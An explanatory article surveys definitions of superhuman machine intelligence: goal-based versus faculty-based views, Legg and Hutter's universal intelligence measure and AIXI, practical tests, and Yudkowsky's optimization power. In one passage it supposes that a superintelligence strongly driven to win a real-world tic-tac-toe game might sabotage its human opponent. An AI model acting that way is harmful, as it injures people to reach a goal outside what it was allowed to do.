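# Defining superhuman machine intelligence: reaching goals efficiently or surpassing people in every cognitive faculty

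## What it means to call a machine superhuman

Superhuman machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do intellectual work beyond what people can do. The idea is simple when applied to a single task. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. Superhuman intelligence is much harder to define for a machine as a whole, and researchers, companies and legislators have proposed conflicting definitions.

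Some chess programs can beat every human player but do nothing else. An imaginary office system could handle most of what clerks, bookkeepers and paralegals do in a day, at a small fraction of their wages. It may be no better than a competent clerk at any one job, but it can do far more jobs. Unlike a clerk, though, it can't remember instructions from one day to the next, so a manager who explains on Monday how the firm likes its invoices has to explain it again on Tuesday. Somebody who cares about how much work gets done might well call the office system superhuman, while somebody who means an intellect that outdoes ours in every respect would not call either machine superhuman.

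### The classic definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers still quote this definition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes it along with Good's argument that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

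Good's argument uses only one of the activities in his definition, designing machines. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at this but was hopeless at poetry and diplomacy could set off the process he described without meeting his definition of ultraintelligence. Good did not list the activities he meant or give a unit for distinguishing "far surpass" from "surpass". He put most of his effort into a theory of how the brain represents meaning, because he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the brain or human thought.

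The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he named social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The intellect could run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they perform tasks no individual can, but held that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under this definition, great strength in some fields does not make up for weakness in many others, though Bostrom did not specify how much weakness "practically" allows.

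The numbers in Bostrom's paper measure hardware, and he had no comparable figure for wisdom or social skill. He multiplied about 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get a high estimate for the brain of roughly 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14, working from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12. On these assumptions, a computer that passes either estimate has the raw capacity of a brain, but it may still have no wisdom, because superintelligence also requires software, as Bostrom noted.

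Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines the term in two slightly different ways. In one, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". In the other, which Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture critical of the book, superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Outperforming "humans" is presumably easier than outperforming the best of them, but the first definition requires it in more domains. Wilks observed that Bostrom concedes the vagueness, and that the definition needs to cover many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. But Bostrom's definition includes no test for "cognitive performance", just as Good's included none for "intellectual activities".

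Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything we have now. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

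*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes that Katja Grace wrote in 2014 for a reading group on the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Grace also pointed out that some forms are harder to measure than others. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one would. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten. One of the research projects she suggested was to develop a measure of general intelligence that separates quality from speed.

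People disagree about whether speed should count as intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) argued that if an agent and its surroundings both sped up by the same factor, their interactions would not change. He added that people are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster. But an agent that sped up alone would have more time to think about each observation and might decide better, so Hutter did not claim that speed and intelligence could be clearly separated. Good seems to have had a similar doubt about raw speed. He guessed that computers would send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once (quoted on organism.earth).

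Two abbreviations have since become standard. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, means one far above human level across nearly all of them. The terms can overlap. Hutter counted as AGI anything at general human level "or beyond", which makes every ASI an AGI as well. The chess program is neither. The office system could fairly be called an AGI if "most cognitive tasks" means most office tasks, but the case is weak if remembering things counts as a cognitive task in its own right.

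### Two kinds of definition

That last disagreement recurs throughout the subject. A goal-based definition measures intelligence by how well or how efficiently a system reaches goals, regardless of its internal workings. Hutter used one such definition, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg, another AI researcher, turned it into a formal measure by averaging success over all computable tasks. A faculty-based definition requires a system to match or surpass people in every cognitive faculty on a list. A faculty is a broad ability, such as perception, learning, memory or reasoning, that tests try to isolate from the others. Google DeepMind, for example, has drawn up a list of ten.

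An examiner using a goal-based definition measures results, such as games won, contracts drafted correctly or money earned. Under a faculty-based definition, she has to test each ability separately so that strong reasoning cannot hide a failure of memory. Suppose the makers of the office system give it a file where it writes notes each evening and rereads them each morning. If it now gets the invoices right, an examiner with a goal-based definition has no remaining objection. One with a faculty-based definition must first decide whether the file counts as memory or only compensates for the lack of it.

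Few real proposals rely only on goals or only on faculties. Hutter defended his goal-based definition by arguing that it implicitly captures most, if not all, of the traits people associate with rational intelligence, including reasoning, creativity, pattern recognition, memorization and planning. That argument appeals to faculties, and one could dispute it. Bostrom moved between the two approaches. In his answer to the website Edge's 2009 question to contributors, *What Will Change Everything?*, he used "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that included creativity, social intuition and wisdom, which is close to a list of faculties. The "domains of interest" in his 2014 book are nearer to goals, since people are mostly interested in a domain for what they can get done in it.

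Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, combined the goal-based and faculty-based definitions more deliberately. He graded performance within a domain, or class of problems, on five levels: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. A strongly superhuman machine beats all humans by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs so well that improvement is impossible. A superintelligence has to reach one of those two levels in every cognitive domain, which is a faculty-based requirement with domains in place of faculties. Yudkowsky then added a goal-based condition, that no person should be able to think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it chooses.

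### What every definition has to settle

Anyone who proposes either kind of definition has to specify what the machine does better, whom it outperforms, what resources it uses, and how to combine results from different tasks into an overall judgment.

Whether a machine can outperform people at a task depends partly on what the task includes. Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe as an example. Two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human within the rules. If it were strongly driven to win a game played in the real world, though, it might sabotage its opponent. The same machine has room to be superhuman only when the task includes actions outside the game. The example also shows why a definition of superhuman intelligence cannot require a machine to beat people at everything, since no machine can do better than draw against people who already play perfectly.

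The choice of people matters as much as the choice of tasks. The reference group may be the median adult, the best expert in each field, or a large organization. Good chose the cleverest person, and Bostrom in 1998 chose the best human brains. Yudkowsky set a higher standard for a superintelligence's estimates, which should hold up against those of any human or human group. A machine that outdid every individual scientist but achieved less than a large laboratory could therefore meet Good's standard and not Yudkowsky's. The group's ability is usually measured with a human baseline, which is the performance of a sample of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Reliability also matters. Yudkowsky's weakly superhuman machine beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, a much weaker standard than always beating everyone.

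The classic definitions mostly leave out the time and computation a machine needs. Chess shows why these cannot be ignored. As Hutter pointed out, a perfect way to play is already known in principle: follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. No computer in our universe could finish the calculation. If a definition sets no limit on time or computation, a program that nobody can run counts as the strongest chess player. Setting a limit raises another question, which Hutter asked but did not quite answer. If two programs give identical responses and one is faster, is the faster one more intelligent? It is certainly worth more to an employer who pays by the hour.

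Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose testers score the office system on ten abilities, with the human level at 100 for each, and find 200 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory. The average is 180, well above the human level. A stricter rule is dominance, which requires a system to be at least as good as people on every ability and better on at least one, so a strength can't offset a weakness. The system fails this test because its profile is jagged, far above people on some abilities and below them on others. The choice of rule also affects what counts as progress. Doubling the nine high scores would raise the average to 360 but bring the system no closer to dominance. Raising only memory, from 0 to 100, would increase the average just to 190, but the system would then meet the dominance rule.

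### Three meanings of "efficiency"

Writers on both sides use the word "efficient", and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Resource efficiency, which is what engineers usually mean by efficiency, is the results obtained per unit of time, computation, energy or money. Bostrom meant something like this when he wrote in his Edge answer that machines could in principle process information more efficiently than biological nervous systems. This kind of efficiency makes the office system attractive to an employer.

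A system is efficient relative to people when no human advice would improve its choices or estimates. Yudkowsky illustrated this for estimates with the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence may get the number wrong, but a person should not be able to predict that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since its estimate would already account for that. Efficiency in this sense does not depend on how much energy the system uses, so a system could qualify even if every decision took a power station's output.

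Skill-acquisition efficiency, the idea behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. If two systems start out knowing equally little, one that masters a new game after ten rounds learns more efficiently than one that needs ten million.

A system can be efficient in one of these three senses without being efficient in the others. No grandmaster's advice would help a strong enough chess program choose its moves, so within chess it is efficient relative to people, however much electricity it uses. If its programmers fixed its rules of play in advance, it acquires no new skill. The office system costs little to run, so it is resource-efficient. But however quickly it learns the firm's habits during the day, it has to relearn them the next morning, so a clerk who remembers Monday's instructions can correct its work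 on Tuesday.

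## Universal intelligence: success averaged over all computable tasks

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to measure the intelligence of any system, from a fly to a machine far more intelligent than people. They summarized definitions from psychologists and AI researchers as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting definition is about as purely goal-based as a definition can be, since it mentions neither faculties nor people.

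### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.

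One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, twice as much as with either of the other guesses. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

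The agent learns its goal from the reward. An examiner can explain a task to a person in words, but Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. In a narrow sense every agent has the same goal, to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. However, any fixed rate makes rewards beyond some horizon count for almost nothing, and some tasks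 need a longer horizon. Legg and Hutter instead considered only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so the split between early and late rewards is part of each environment's definition. The agent's success in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, a number between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they could not all be weighted equally. The weights have to shrink quickly enough for the sum to stay finite, and Legg and Hutter gave more complex environments less weight.

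Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, but a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's K is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Program length depends on the programming language, so K is always defined relative to a specific reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer (a universal Turing machine).

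An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each additional bit of complexity halves it. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter justified these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler. When simple environments carry more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will do better on average.

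A more intelligent agent won't do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no, but he will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Their measure includes games with such traps but gives them less weight, because a game with a trap generally takes more bits to describe than the same game without one.

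Complexity is different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment could give the full reward whatever the agent does. It would be easy, but its complexity would give it a tiny weight in the average.

### A worked example

Imagine that only three environments exist, and that two agents, A and B, earn the following in them.

| Environment | K | Weight | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
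| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.0625 + 0.003, or about 0.291. Agent B scores 0.175 + 0.1 + 0.028, or about 0.303. B's score is only slightly higher, although its unweighted average is 0.8 and A's is 0.5. B's large advantage in the complex environment adds very little to its total.

The weights also determine how much each improvement adds to the score. Raising A's reward in the complex environment from 0.1 to 0.9 would add 0.025, the same as raising its reward in the simple environment from 0.9 to 1.0. A small improvement on an easy task can therefore count as much as a large improvement on a hard one.

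For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rated Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, very low. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so the game has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They ranked it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program gains at least a little reward on almost every task.

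Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain handles information from human senses, which is of little use in most computable environments, so they wondered whether people might score no better than some machine learning algorithms. The formula can be used to rank one agent above another in intelligence, but somebody would have to measure people too before anyone could tell whether either agent is superhuman.

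Critics have also questioned the sum itself. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the weights assume all environments are commensurable, meaning that it makes sense to compare results across them and add them into a single number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. That choice of basis matters in the example, where equal weights would turn B's narrow win into a large one.

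### The choice of reference machine

If the examiner switches to another reference machine, on which the three environments have complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits, the weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. Agent A then scores 0.484 and agent B 0.428. This reverses their ranking, even though the agents are the same and no complexity has changed by more than one bit.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machine is itself simple. A theorem guarantees that switching reference machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A difference of a hundred bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits. In Υ, however, each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, and the environments with the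 shortest programs carry the largest weights.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Its results concern AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined before he and Legg published their measure. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving simpler ones a higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, as long as AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine. In that case, the weights 2^(−K) are both AIXI's initial beliefs, known as its prior, and the weights used to average rewards in Υ, so AIXI maximizes the same average that Υ measures.

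Leike and Hutter studied what happens when the two machines differ. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a very high prior probability to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call this a dogmatic prior. An AIXI that uses this machine will not deviate unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low. It also never learns that the penalty is not real, because it would have to deviate to find out. If the policy is bad, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

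An examiner can get a similar result without changing AIXI by scoring agents with a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

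Leike and Hutter proved that dropping the weights and requiring dominance across all environments does not avoid the problem. If two policies act differently in some situation, there is a computable environment that leads to that situation and then gives full reward forever for one of the actions and nothing for the other. No policy can therefore dominate another across all computable environments. No machine, however capable, could dominate people in this sense, or even a policy of doing nothing. A dominance rule can only work for a limited list of tasks or faculties, which somebody has to choose.

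It is hard to rule out such machines as too contrived for anyone to use, because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter agreed that theirs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how short a program each universal machine needs to imitate the others, but found that the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs. That would leave open which standard machine to choose, and it would still allow some bad machines. A machine that keeps AIXI on a policy whenever that policy's expected reward exceeds 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run a good machine's programs.

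Another reply is that experience will correct a bad starting point. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences of data, and that a predictor can largely overcome the problem by starting with a large stock of existing knowledge. This is a good answer for prediction, where the next item arrives whatever the predictor guessed, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to act, because a dogmatic agent never collects the data that would correct its beliefs. Extra exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible on any reference machine, but it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

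A ranking based on the measure may still be informative if the examiner chooses a plain reference machine in advance and reports it along with the score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows this practice and includes the prior in its notation for the measure.

### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for calculating K. To confirm that a 100-bit program is the shortest one that produces some output, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running after a year, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is slow. This is the halting problem, which Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, identified as one of the measure's two major limitations. They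 suggested avoiding it with the Speed Prior, which treats a program as simple only if it is both short and fast.

Legg and Hutter did not think the problem invalidated their definition, which they compared to the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can run many tests and improve them over time. If they defined randomness as passing today's tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore preferred an ideal definition with imperfect tests.

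*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity (K) by generating random programs to serve as environments. Each program's bits are chosen by coin toss, so each additional bit halves the chance of generating that particular program. Short programs therefore appear more often, which gives the sample the right weights. The agent interacts with each environment for a fixed number of rounds, and its AIQ is the average reward over all the sampled programs.

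Legg and Veness used an extended version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They gave each program 1,000 computation steps per round and discarded those that ran over, which also removed programs that never stop. About 90% stayed within the limit. One random bit in each program determined whether the rewards were reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score zero. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, but by 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

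They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the ranking matched their expectations. From lowest to highest, it ran from a random agent to one that only tracks the average reward of each action, then three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical program that approximates AIXI. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell from the top of the ranking because it learns slowly. Patience mattered here too, since the examiner's choice of episode length affected which agent scored as more intelligent.

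Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which it output observations and rewards, did not qualitatively change the results. This is weak evidence that the measure is less fragile in practice than Leike and Hutter's constructed examples might suggest. The changes were small variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point.

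Legg and Veness did not give the AIQ test to people, but they reported a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues. It used small environments with three, six or nine states and random transitions between them. People did no better there than a simple learning algorithm that keeps its estimates in a table. Legg and Veness suspected that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms better than people. If so, a program might be superhuman on this kind of test and still be useless for anything people care about.

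The C-test, which is related to the universal intelligence measure, has been used to score people. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed it in the 1990s. Test-takers continue letter sequences of increasing complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. Legg and Hutter found the human results intuitively reasonable, but objected that the test has people spot patterns without requiring them to act. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes a new C-test for what it calls "supraintelligence", with language models as part of the reference.

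### No term for cost

MC-AIXI's AIQ score rose as Legg and Veness let it search more before each action, with no deduction for the extra computation. Υ has no term for computation either. If two office systems do the same work and one uses a thousand times as much electricity, they have the same universal intelligence. AIXI, the extreme case, has the highest score, but no computer could ever run it.

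Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational resources out of their definition. They argued that a definition does not need to mention limits on resources if those limits are an unavoidable part of reality. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they thought it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they used so much computation. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They also accepted that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Leike and Hutter later made this precise by showing that an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a long enough table, and then acts arbitrarily, scores almost as well as AIXI.

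The measure rewards learning quickly from data, because an agent that needs fewer rounds to work out which actions bring reward will generally collect more of it. It does not include resource use, so anyone interested in resource efficiency has to add that separately. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does this for energy, after replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks.

### A continuum from AGI to AIXI

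Nearly two decades after proposing the measure, Legg and Hutter returned to it with twelve co-authors in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first released in June 2026 and since revised. The report uses universal intelligence to describe AI progress as a continuum. It places AGI at about the level of the median person and ASI much further along, where a system exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The theoretical endpoint is AIXI, which improving ASIs could approach but never reach. A system that matched experts on all tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI.

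The continuum is an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured positions on it. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and they give no value of Υ for a person, an AGI or an ASI. They also allow that real systems may have uneven abilities even if the underlying scale is smooth. A trained language model can't be placed directly on the same scale as AIXI, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison would first give AIXI the model's training data.

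They concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in our world. One could restrict the tasks to those that interest people now or will in the future, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Their working definition of ASI therefore compares systems with people instead of using a score.

An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in about a tenth of the time or less. That group is the size of a large corporation or an entire specialized research field. Bostrom refused in 1998 to count such organizations as intellects, but this comparison uses them as the standard, and the ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies.

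The year 2010 keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case they could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. The report assumes that ten years of work starting from 2010 would not be enough to build one.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. This is close to efficiency relative to people. They set it aside partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people using AI might still add something far into the range of ASI. They also thought the term "obsolescence" would mislead readers, because even when people can no longer contribute any thinking, somebody still has to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

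### Testing a system against the ASI bar

The definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected would be easier to test, at least in part. An examiner could have a system work on some problems alone and on others with a team of experts, then compare the results. If the experts improved the results, people would not be obsolete. The test could not prove that people are obsolete, though, because other experts might still help.

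Nobody could run the equivalent experiment for the definition based on 20,000 experts working for ten years. It would require 200,000 person-years for a single problem, and the experts could not forget what the world has learned since 2010. An examiner could instead ask a system to solve problems that occupied whole research fields between 2010 and 2020. But a model trained on the later literature may reproduce memorized answers, and a model trained only on older text would be a different system from the one being tested.

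Open problems avoid this difficulty. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent AI proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. A machine that solves a problem specialists had long failed to solve has outdone their actual efforts. We can only guess whether it would have outdone tens of thousands of them working together, because no group of that size ever tried. Success in mathematics is also little evidence of success at "virtually all" other tasks.

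A more systematic approach would be to compare the system with teams of one, ten and a hundred experts and extrapolate to larger groups. The extrapolation would be unreliable, since adding people helps a lot with some tasks and very little with others. Formal tests could include problems too hard for any team to solve, and the C-test in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) is an attempt at such a test. But researchers would still have to work out how a score on letter sequences relates to what a research field can achieve in ten years.

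Requiring speed also creates a problem. Genewein and colleagues list the need to run experiments in real time among the limits that even an ASI could not escape, because some biological and social processes cannot be simulated precisely enough. If a medical question requires following patients for ten years, no system can answer it by observation in one year, however intelligent it is. An examiner would have to exclude such tasks, or a system could fail the test for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

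Showing that a system falls short is much easier. The large group can give any task to its best member, so a system that loses to a single expert also loses to the group. An examiner who found experts who beat the system in enough different fields could rule out ASI without assembling the rest of the group.

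## Optimization power and efficiency relative to people, tested on chess and Go

Universal intelligence is an average over infinitely many environments, and nobody can calculate it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a goal-based measure for a single outcome, called optimization power, which expresses how small a target a system hit among all possible outcomes. He used it to define intelligence, after adding a term for the resources used. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, also use another standard, by which a machine has overtaken people once no human advice can improve what it does. Chess and Go programs have beaten the best players for years, and the record in Go shows that a machine can be far better than people and still benefit from their advice.

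### Counting bits

To calculate optimization power, an examiner has to know which outcomes the system prefers and how many outcomes are possible. She ranks the outcomes by the system's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one it reached, and divides by the total. She then converts this fraction to bits:

optimization power = log₂ (possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

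Suppose the office system has to pick one of 1,024 possible staff rotas. If it finds the best one, it has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. The second-best rota is worth 9 bits, because two of the 1,024 are at least as good. A rota from the middle of the ranking is worth 1 bit. A clerk who found the eighth-best rota would score 7 bits, so the system hit a target eight times smaller than hers.

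Yudkowsky chose bits because the fractions soon become too small to handle. Randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Bits also add up across independent tasks. Perfect rotas for two separate offices are together a target of 1 in 1,048,576, or 20 bits. A chess program's total therefore grows with every game it wins, although its programmers did their work only once.

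A high score does not prove that a system has a goal. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking pattern, one can always imagine a mind that wanted exactly that pattern and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky guarded against this by requiring that attributing a goal to a system shorten the description of what it does. "It wanted this exact pattern" fails that test because it takes as long to describe as the pattern itself. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal either, since "it always lands heads" fully describes its behavior.

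### The choice of outcomes and baseline

Tim Tyler, an early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, objected that the score seems to depend on the size of the problem more than on anything else. For example, a machine that aims only to print the smallest non-negative whole number will print 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, there are 10 billion possible outcomes and the machine scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same trivial decision.

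One reply is to weigh outcomes by how likely they were to happen anyway, instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Two bits then means there was a one in four chance of doing this well by default. If an idle printer would have printed 0 anyway, the machine scores zero bits on either printer.

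That fixes the example but makes the answer depend on the default. A win at chess against a decent opponent scores a great many bits if the default is a player who makes random legal moves, since such a player would almost never win. The same win scores only one bit if the default is the opponent's equal, who would win half the time. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, the commenter pointed out, but measuring how much easier already requires the theory of difficulty that the measure was supposed to provide.

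Optimization power could be measured with human play as the default. Ten bits would then mean that a person would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. This works only up to the human level. If no person ever does as well as the machine, the fraction of human attempts that match it is zero and its score is infinite, whether it beats everyone narrowly or easily. Yudkowsky had a different reason for not starting from people. He argued that our sense of what is impressive is a poor unit of measurement, because solutions that come to us without effort seem too obvious to count, even when a chimpanzee could never find them.

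Another commenter objected that the more you know about a program, the less its success surprises you, so nothing would count as an optimizer if you had complete knowledge. But the relevant surprise is what you would feel if you assumed no optimizer was present. Knowing how an engine works does not change how rarely random moves would win its games.

The measure can also score an easy task above a hard one. Under Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a commenter named Toby compared writing 10 million binary digits that are all the same with writing 10 million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so it is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so it is worth fewer bits, even though writing music is hard and anyone can write a program for the first task in a few lines.

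Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. A searcher who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than finding a song. He suggested judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is to find a program that solves it. Toby's critics and defenders could both accept this, but it means that the bits in an outcome don't measure how much thinking went into it. Someone else noted that if the searcher also learned how close each attempt came, the first task would again be the easier one.

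A smaller flaw is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the gaps, but the revised score depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome could never happen. The paper concludes that the search for a good measure continues.

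Few of these objections matter when two systems face the same task with the same possible outcomes and the same default, because the system with more bits got the better result. The objections matter a great deal when someone adds up bits from chess, tacos and staff rotas to measure intelligence.

### Adding breadth and cost

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked in 2008 what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A firm that hires a thousand clerks may produce better rotas than the office scheduling system without being any more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is different from raw optimization power, measured in bits.

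"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue played chess very well but could do nothing else. Kasparov could also act outside the game, for example by knocking the computer off the table if he had been free to win by any means.

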